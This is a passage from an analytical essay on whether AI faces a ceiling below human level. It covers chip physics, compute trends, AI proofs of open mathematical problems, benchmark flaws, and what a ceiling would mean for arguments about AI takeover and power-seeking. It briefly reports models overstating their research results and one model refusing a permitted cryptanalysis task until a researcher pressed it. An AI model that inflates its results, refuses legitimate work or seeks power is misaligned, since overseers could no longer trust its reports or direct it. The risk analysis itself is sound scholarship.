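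Ho and colleagues leave out chips that work in other ways. In a comment on Dettmers's essay (2025), a reader named Dirk Bruere objected that it too ignored analog devices such as *memristors*, components whose electrical resistance can store a number. If each memristor in a grid stores one weight, applying voltages to the rows produces currents proportional to voltage times weight, and the currents add up where the wires join. The grid multiplies and adds without moving the weights, which removes most of the memory bottleneck. The disadvantages are noise and the need to convert the results back into digital form.

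Optical chips send data as light, so they don't have to charge long wires, but light is hard to store and optical components are much larger than transistors. Reversible chips charge and discharge their wires gradually and recover most of the energy, which an ordinary chip throws away each time it discharges a wire. Taking twice as long roughly halves the loss. Such a chip could in principle go below the floor that Ho and colleagues calculated, but it would be slower and would need a completely different design. None of these technologies has replaced ordinary chips for large AI models, and it would be unwise to assume that one soon will.

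### The forecast after one year

The supply of computing power kept growing in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the AI chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

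This doesn't refute what Dettmers says about prices, because capacity can grow through higher spending as well as better chips, and Dettmers expected spending to rise until it became unaffordable. Growth at this rate also can't last very long. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips already needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026. Five more years of 2.5-fold annual growth would multiply capacity by nearly 100. If efficiency did not improve, the chips would use about 1,000 gigawatts, over a quarter of the electricity the world now generates.

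Developers can also make better use of the hardware they have. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls several-fold each year, perhaps tenfold or more, though the estimates are very uncertain. To find out why, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the published methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If this also holds for large models, it matters less that the transformer may be close to optimal, because most of the progress has come from better data.

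The most striking evidence from 2026 concerns *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the usual measure, called pretraining loss or log-perplexity. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens in a test text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, and one that always gave it a probability of one half would score 0.69.

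In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and 17 per cent a year in the second.

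The same record shows why a plateau looked plausible when Dettmers was writing. As Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training. But hardware limits don't seem to have caused the plateau. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the sudden drop came from applying two years of delayed research and unused computing power at once. If gw is right, the new pace won't last.

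Another reason for caution is that the test set is small. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against the computing power used in training. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the improvement required exponentially more resources, as Dettmers would predict.

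Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives Anthropic's own figures, notes that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Conversely, the Swedish site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that improvement in loss sped up in 2026 but improvement on two broad indexes of capability did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

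Dettmers predicted that scaling had at most two years left, so the forecast could still come true by the end of 2027. After one year, however, the evidence is against it. Capability has at least kept to its earlier trend, and progress in pretraining, where a plateau had seemed most likely, has sped up.

### Slower progress or a ceiling?

Even if Dettmers is right that linear progress needs exponential resources, this limits the pace of progress but doesn't stop it at any particular level. Suppose each step of progress needs ten times as much computing power as the one before. If the supply grows 2.5-fold a year, a step takes two and a half years. If growth slows to 20 per cent a year, a step takes more than 12 years.

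There is a real ceiling only if the growth itself ends. If spending on AI and its electricity supply never rose above current levels, software stopped improving, and chips reached the floor calculated by Ho and colleagues and stayed there, a 200-fold gain in efficiency would allow a little over two more steps. Whether that would be enough to reach human level depends on how many steps away it is, which the essay does not estimate.

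It would also be quite a coincidence if the limit on machines fell at human level. Dettmers argues that human intelligence has a physical limit too, because a pregnant woman could not get enough energy from food to support a fetus with a larger brain. If so, that limit comes from digestion and is unrelated to the price of chips or the capacity of a power grid. The limits on machines could be lower than ours or far higher.

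Electricity prices suggest that running costs would not keep machines below human level. In 2023, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, five years of power for an H100 cost about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price. A machine running at 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of the range of estimates for the brain based on counting spikes, would use about 40 kilowatts, or $4 of electricity an hour. If its chips cost ten times as much as its power, the total would be $44 an hour, which is within the range of skilled workers' pay, and the machine could run day and night.

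## What does the performance of AI systems show about a ceiling?

If digital machines have a ceiling below human level, they should keep failing at something people can do, however much developers improve them. Only some of the arguments for a ceiling predict what that is.

| Argument | What digital machines should fail at |
|---|---|
| Non-computable insight (Penrose) | Tasks that need real understanding, above all in mathematics |
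| Chaotic or analog dynamics | No particular task |
| Quantum states in the brain | Tasks where people have a quantum advantage, none of them identified so far |
| Complex, non-ergodic systems (Landgrebe and Smith) | Anything unlike the training data, including open-ended conversation |
| Living tissue (Roli and colleagues) | Finding new uses for things, and mathematical discovery |

The Gödelian argument doesn't name any theorem that machines can't prove. But Penrose expected machines' lack of understanding to show in their performance, and he thought people used their non-computable ability in mathematics, so mathematics is the natural place to start looking for a ceiling.

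### Open problems in 2026

A few years ago, people made fun of language models because they couldn't reliably multiply, as djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. By December 2026, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had fallen within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. (The ranking depends on how often papers mention a problem.)

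Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. The share was about the same in the largest single batch, which OpenAI released on 6 October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 78 counterexamples among the batch's 372 results, or 21 per cent. These figures suggest that AI is not mainly good at finding counterexamples, even though a fast machine can test a great many candidates.

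The first of the famous results concerned how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of 1, nearly every point has four others at distance 1, giving about 2n pairs. With a spacing of 1/5, nearly every point has 12, because 3² + 4² = 5² adds eight slanting neighbours to the four straight ones, and the total is about 6n. Finer grids give even more pairs, but the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better than these grids.

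An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. It showed that, for some fixed number d greater than zero, there are arrangements of n points with more than n^(1+d) pairs, for ever larger n. Any single drawing is compatible with the conjecture, so testing drawings one at a time could not disprove it. The disproof needed a general method of construction and a proof that the method still works as n grows. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* cites work on this problem as a significant contribution that AI made autonomously.

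The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the claim that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on one particular line. If it is true, the number of primes up to a given size can't stray far from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's Claude models. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the proof adapts a method that had worked on a related problem, which used polynomials with a zero repeated many times at a single point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of such repeated zeros, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for imitating them.

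Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code, without a paper. The code is in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a small program called a kernel can check step by step. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the code compiled without errors and used only Lean's three standard axioms. Several kernels written by different people accepted the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after two separate tools confirmed that the theorem proved was the same as the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library.

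The third case is a proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had calculated with the theory for decades, but nobody had proved that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In October, OpenAI announced a computer-checked AI proof and gave it to a committee of five experts, who withheld it from the public while they reviewed it. (The second half of the prize problem, about the lowest energy a particle in the theory can have, was still open in late November.) Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report on the committee's behalf that the logic was the easy part to check, since a computer could do it. The formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory constructed was really Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to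 devise stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

A mismatch between a theorem and its Lean statement is easy to miss. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

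Proofs in ordinary prose carry more risk. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), an AI checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, including one on unit distances. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions held after revision. In another case, three reviews by other AI systems found nothing wrong with a proof, but OSVerify then found an error that broke it. So AI systems make and overlook mathematical mistakes, as people do, but another program caught these.

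### What remains of Penrose's case

None of this refutes the claim that human understanding is non-computable. A program that printed every consequence of Lean's axioms would eventually have reached the Riemann hypothesis, so proving it required nothing non-computable.

But "eventually" could mean an impossibly long time. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^1,700 strings of 1,000 symbols, and most interesting proofs are longer than that. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's October results took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes an OpenAI statement that the tokens needed to find the solutions for ten results in August would have cost about $2,000 altogether. The models therefore tried a vanishingly small share of the possibilities, so something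 in them must have been good at picking which ones to try. They did this by computation, though we would call it insight in a mathematician.

OpenAI's model produced 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9 per cent. People had not solved the remaining problems either, so the model's failures do not show that those problems need non-computable insight that humans have.

A better reply for Penrose is that the models learned from centuries of human proofs, and perhaps only recombine insights that people had first. Some of the results fit this description. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) sorts the October results by whether their central device was new or a combination of known ones. A result about fluid flows that can carry out any computation, for example, joined three existing constructions. But it classes the devices in other results as new, including a way of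 reasoning about blurred observations of electrons that settled a conjecture about ionised atoms. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in two solutions to problems that "could not be farther apart", and called both solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

Human mathematicians also borrow most of their techniques. If a machine can learn human insights from text and then prove things that the people who wrote the text couldn't, the source of those insights matters little for its performance.

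Human help during the work is harder to rule out. Epoch AI counts a problem as "solved by AI" only if the core ideas unambiguously came from the AI, and it refused to count a solution whose authors said they couldn't clearly separate their own reasoning from the machine's. Alpöge, an expert, worked on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude for about six weeks, which makes that proof weaker evidence of what a machine can do alone than the unit distance result is.

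People might still have understanding in a stronger sense. Alpöge admits not having mastered large parts of the proof, and a prose version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to Maier, nobody in late November could explain the proof from beginning to end. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who held that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 results, they could use them to do many new things.

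If machines lack some important kind of understanding, they should be bad at explaining their proofs and at using the ideas elsewhere, and this may turn out to be true. But Penrose argued that people have a special advantage in finding out which mathematical statements are true, and there is no longer much reason to expect such an advantage to keep them permanently ahead of machines.

### Are the tests any good?

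Landgrebe and Smith don't accept rising test scores as evidence of general intelligence, and they are partly right. Their main example in *Why machines will still not rule the world* is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored around 80 per cent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

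A model's score will be too low if the test rejects correct work, and too high if the answers have leaked. When another company released a harder version with unpublished problems, leading models scored about 23 per cent. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the harder problems caused some of the drop.

They add that AI systems used as judges favour long answers, and that companies have privately tested many versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best score. They explain all this by Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. But they say it "would of course be a mistake" to treat faulty tests as proof that machine intelligence is impossible.

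They predict that machines will fail on sequences of tokens absent from their training material. The solution to an open problem is a very clear example of such a sequence. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so no proof of it could have been in the training data. A Lean kernel also accepts a proof only if it is valid, however long or confident the answer is.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is a logic system, with rules that never change, and that their argument is about people and their surroundings. That is fair, but they would have to give up the general form of their prediction. The better test of their view would then be ordinary work, where the goals are vague and nobody can check the answer mechanically.

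### Where machines still fall short

Epoch AI ran such a test on tasks drawn from its own research and published the results in November 2026. None of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent when graded by hand, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. That discrepancy supports Landgrebe and Smith's complaint about benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

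In October, Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a method of training AI as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method, which is the kind of leak that Landgrebe and Smith worry about.

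Models also seem to be poor judges of research. In August, Baig, Joren and Benton published a test called TASTE, in which a model chooses the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Random guessing would score between about 40 and 60 per cent 19 times out of 20, so even the best model may have had little or no skill. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November, two scored near chance and one below it.

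The definition of human level used here excludes physical work, but that is where machines lag furthest. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, and factory robots are faster and more precise than people at repetitive jobs. But no robot has the all-round competence of a plumber, who works in cramped and unfamiliar places and can tell by feel when a thread is about to strip. Robots have managed cooking and laundry with a person controlling them remotely, so the mechanical parts are not the whole problem. On their own, those robots lack the person's skill. Language models could learn from an enormous existing stock of text, but nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel as they work.

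### Do the gaps look physical?

The gap between Astra and Fable on Epoch AI's tasks cannot come from any difference between brains and computers, because both models are digital and run on similar chips. Computers have multiplied perfectly since the 1940s, so the models that couldn't multiply failed because of how those particular programs worked. Landgrebe and Smith cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper in which "reasoning" models broke down on puzzles as they got longer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg. A program of a few lines can solve it for any number of discs.

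Penrose's theory is a poor fit for the strengths and weaknesses of AI systems. If machines lacked a non-computable kind of insight, one would expect them to struggle with deep mathematics before they struggled to pick out the main finding of a report, but the reverse has happened. The weaknesses also don't suggest that the problem is missing quantum states or inaccurate simulation of chaos, since neither would explain why digital machines are worse at judging research proposals than at proving theorems.

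A more ordinary explanation is that machines do best where success is easy to check. A developer can have a model attempt a million proofs or programs, test each one automatically and train the model on those that worked. Developers can't do this with research proposals, because experts often disagree about their value, which may take years to become clear. With robots, each attempt takes time and may break something.

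Landgrebe and Smith's theory fits these results better than Penrose's. They would expect machines to be strong in mathematics and weak in open-ended work, which is roughly what the tests found. If the weakness comes from a shortage of feedback and data, scores on open-ended work should rise as developers find ways to supply them, whereas Landgrebe and Smith expect machines never to do such work well. One year's results can't decide between the two explanations. The lack of progress on TASTE between August and November slightly favours Landgrebe and Smith's, but that evidence is limited to 92 pairs of proposals and three months.

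## What would a ceiling change in arguments about catastrophic risk?

The 2026 test results do not rule out a ceiling on some abilities, such as judging research proposals. Whether such a ceiling would make anyone safer depends on which arguments about AI catastrophe would still hold if machines stayed below human level.

### Which premises need human-level machines?

The best-known argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (1966), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". If it happened and the machines' goals conflicted with ours, people might be unable to stop them.

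Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divides the argument into three premises, each of which assumes that no disaster or deliberate decision gets in the way:

1. There will be machines at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be machines more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that, there will be machines as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

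Chalmers supports the first premise partly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that we will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce roughly what people do, and that such a simulation would count as AI. Most of the proposed ceilings are objections to this argument. Chalmers also argues, without relying on copying brains, that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster.

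The second premise requires a method that developers can keep improving. Machine learning is probably one, but brain simulation is not, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain itself.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is over 100 times as intelligent as the people who started the process. But if the gain starts at 10 per cent and halves with each generation, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

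Chalmers lists several obstacles to an intelligence explosion. Human intelligence might be close to the highest possible level, people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might diminish. Growth in one ability, such as programming, might not lead to growth in other important abilities. People or machines might also be able to continue but not do so, because of a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop. Chalmers considers a decision to stop the most likely obstacle. A physical ceiling at human level would be an obstacle of the first kind.

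A later argument asks for much less. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives six premises about what will happen by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at some set of tasks that give power in today's world, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for those plans.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
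3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of these systems will seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value the future could have had.

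The tasks in the first premise include scientific research, hacking, military strategy and persuasion. A system has to be better than the best people at some of these, but it can be very bad at everything else. Carlsmith says the premise doesn't require human-level AI, and none of the six premises requires an intelligence explosion.

### What each ceiling would remove

The table supposes that each ceiling is real and shows what would happen to three claims about digital machines.

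| If this were true | Machines reach human level | Intelligence explosion | Carlsmith's first premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some human insight is non-computable | Removed | Weakened | Mostly left alone |
| The brain is a quantum computer | Weakened | Weakened | Mostly left alone |
| General intelligence requires living tissue | Removed | Weakened | Weakened |
| Human-level machines cost too much | Removed while costs stay high | Weakened | Weakened |
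| Machines cannot be conscious | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone |

If people have a non-computable kind of insight, no digital machine will equal them at everything. But nobody has suggested that breaking into a computer network requires such insight, and an intelligence explosion might not require it either. Chalmers points out that an explosion could start with a machine well below human level if it were good enough at designing better machines, though it isn't obvious that such a machine is possible.

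If the brain relies on quantum computation, that would mainly delay developers who want to simulate it, because they would have to wait for better quantum computers. Developers who train machines to do particular tasks could carry on as before.

The living-tissue ceiling might change the most. A machine made of cultured neurons might reach human level, but it would be slow, and nobody could copy what it had learned. Chalmers expects any system with a biological core to be limited in speed, and perhaps in intelligence. Digital machines would still be dangerous if they were good enough at a few tasks, so this ceiling only weakens Carlsmith's first premise.

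If human-level machines were extremely expensive to run, there would be few of them. But if only training were expensive, one rich company or government could pay for it once and then run many copies. High costs might also fall over time, and Carlsmith notes that the risk estimate is for 2070 and would be higher for later dates.

A ceiling on consciousness alone would not undermine any of the three claims. Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behaviour for the purposes of his argument, and Carlsmith counts a system as a planner if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well. Such a ceiling could make the sixth premise slightly more likely to be true. One reason a future run by machines might not be a catastrophe is that the machines could have good lives, which unconscious machines could not.

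### Would other machines have the same ceiling?

Most of the proposed ingredients of human thought are physical, so engineers might one day use them too. Chalmers makes this reply to Lucas and Penrose, pointing out that the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require AI to be a computer. The exception is a nonphysical mind that acts on the brain. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, but accepts that if it were true, human-level AI might be impossible.

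New physics could even increase the risk. Kent (2026) argues in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* that there may well be physics beyond quantum theory that could allow much more powerful computers. In some modified versions of quantum theory, an ideal computer could solve a very hard problem almost as easily as it could check a given solution. Kent doubts that anyone could control a real device precisely enough for that, but thinks a smaller improvement on quantum computers is less far-fetched.

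Kent puts the chance that there are new physical laws connected with consciousness at 20 per cent, the chance that such laws exist and would make computing much more powerful in theory at 12 per cent, and the chance that they exist and would do so in practice in the medium term at 1 per cent. These are personal guesses, and Kent expects many readers to find them high. They imply that if brains do use unknown physics, it is more likely than not that machines could in principle use it to become much more powerful. Kent would therefore prefer people to discover any such physics while they are still designing AI systems, rather than leave the discovery to AI systems that design themselves.

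A physical ceiling on all machines could also be far above human intelligence. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and neither limit applies to a computer. A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres a second takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine the size of a small country could exchange signals between its furthest parts as quickly as a brain does. Carlsmith adds that computers, unlike brains, don't tire after a few hours or wear out after a few decades with no replacement parts. Faster signals don't automatically make a machine more intelligent, but these differences give us no reason to think the highest possible intelligence is close to ours.

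### How machines below human level could be dangerous

Even if no machine ever equals people across the full range of mental work, a machine can be much faster than a person, and its owner can run many copies. A thousand copies working day and night put in as many hours as 4,200 people working 40 hours a week. The copies can divide up a large task and check one another's work, though adding more of them won't remove a blind spot they all share.

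A result from July 2026 shows how this can work. HAWK was a proposed standard for *digital signatures*, which computers use to check that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. Its designers had entered it in a US government competition for signatures that even a quantum computer could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much faster way to attack HAWK.

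HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that an attack was possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Several copies of the model searched for weaknesses together, using published papers and mathematical software. One copy proposed the right idea but rejected it as infeasible. Another found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked.

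Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38. At a billion steps a second, that would take less than five minutes instead of about 585 years. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew their entry the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

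Mythos Preview was not at human level as defined here, and months later newer models still fell short of Epoch AI's standards for ordinary research. But Mythos Preview found a weakness that expert reviewers had missed, and finding it required only that one skill. At the same price, $10 million would pay for a hundred such projects.

The model also had human help. A researcher who knew theoretical computer science, but was no expert on lattices, gave it occasional advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. In a second project, on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, the model at first refused to look for a better attack because it thought there was none to find. A researcher had to keep insisting that it look for something new. If machines lack some kind of judgement, people can supply it, so a ceiling on machines would not set the limit on what people can do with them. Some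 users will be criminals or hostile governments. Carlsmith's estimate covers only AI systems that seek power themselves, so it leaves out this kind of misuse.

In the AES project, the model found its attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers, so experts might have been quicker. Still, the example suggests that a machine can be hard to supervise even if it is less capable than its supervisors overall.

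The HAWK attack harmed nobody. The scheme was not in use, its larger keys are still impractical to break, and Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June, before publishing it. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Carlsmith also warns that a machine that outperforms the best individual may still lose to a large organisation with good technology, including its own AI. A ceiling on general ability would therefore make it harder for machines to take power from humanity, but it wouldn't prevent smaller disasters.

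### The case for "AI without fear"

Landgrebe and Smith draw a more reassuring conclusion. Their book is subtitled *AI without Fear*, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* dismisses as AI hype the idea that hyperintelligent machines will "switch off" mankind.

If they are right about what machines can't do, they have a good case. Taking power from humanity is an extremely open-ended task, because people would resist, bluff and change the rules, and there are no records of earlier machine takeovers to learn from. A machine that could not cope with unfamiliar situations might be excellent at hacking and still fail once people began to fight back. That limitation would make Carlsmith's fifth premise much less likely, even if the first were true.

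But Landgrebe and Smith have not proved that machines can't cope with such situations, and their view also implies a different risk. Putting a machine in charge of a power grid is more dangerous if it handles unexpected situations badly. Landgrebe and Smith blame AI-written code for failures in working software, and cite outages at Amazon in March 2026 as an example.

Another reason for optimism doesn't require a ceiling at human level. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they would then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they far surpassed people.

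One reason is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than 40 new drugs approved for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, and by the 2000s they got less than one. Replacing human researchers with machines would not change this, because the easy discoveries would still come first. Another reason is bottlenecks. If machines can speed up the steps that take nine tenths of a process's time, then even making those steps instantaneous would make the whole process only ten times faster. And exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady gains in chess ratings and weather forecasts.

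Thorstad also finds little support for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers's evidence is that Turing was somewhat better at design than an average person, and that this was enough for him to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that a single example from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, can't show that large gains will continue through dozens of generations.

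*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) partly agrees. It finds that runaway growth, in which capability would become infinite at a definite date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Such growth requires the time between generations to shrink rapidly towards zero. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a year. If every generation takes at least a month, because experiments and chip factories need time, at most 12 fit. But growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite, so this result doesn't rule out a very rapid rise.

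Thorstad's doubts most weaken the argument of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which machines quickly become too intelligent for people to resist. Thorstad limits the conclusion to fears based on that argument. Carlsmith's argument doesn't assume an intelligence explosion, but slower progress would also reduce the risk it describes, because people would have more time to notice and correct early failures. Carlsmith thinks they might not use that time well, and points out that governments have known about climate change for decades without solving it.

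### How much would a ceiling lower the risk?

Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Multiplying the six together gives the total:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

That is a risk of about 5 per cent by 2070. In 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, but the original figures are enough to show the effect of a ceiling. Let R be the risk if there is no ceiling, c the probability that there is one, and k the share of the risk that would remain under it. Then

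total risk = R × (1 − c + ck)

The table uses the product before rounding, about 5.14 per cent, for R.

| Probability of a ceiling | Total if the ceiling removes all the risk | Total if it removes half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 4.6 per cent | 4.9 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 3.9 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 2.8 per cent |

(This treats Carlsmith's 65 per cent for the first premise as if it made no allowance for a ceiling. If it already does, the table counts the ceiling twice.)

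Someone who dismisses the risk on these grounds therefore has to be very confident both that there is a ceiling and that machines below it would be harmless. The HAWK result makes the second claim hard to believe.

It is also hard to justify being very confident in any one ceiling. An argument for a ceiling has to establish four claims, the first being that the brain uses some process and the last that nothing can substitute for it. If each claim has an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the ceiling has a probability of one in 16, or about 6 per cent. Even if such a ceiling would remove all the risk, that probability would lower the total only from 5.1 to 4.8 per cent. Five independent ceilings with the same probability would together lower it to 3.7 per cent.

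These figures are much less precise than they look. Carlsmith warns that multiplying many probabilities can make the result too low, which applies to both the four claims about a ceiling and the six premises about risk. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the six premises, the estimated risk ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. Unless someone is nearly certain of a ceiling, their risk estimate will depend much more on the other premises, such as how hard it is to build capable machines that don't seek power.
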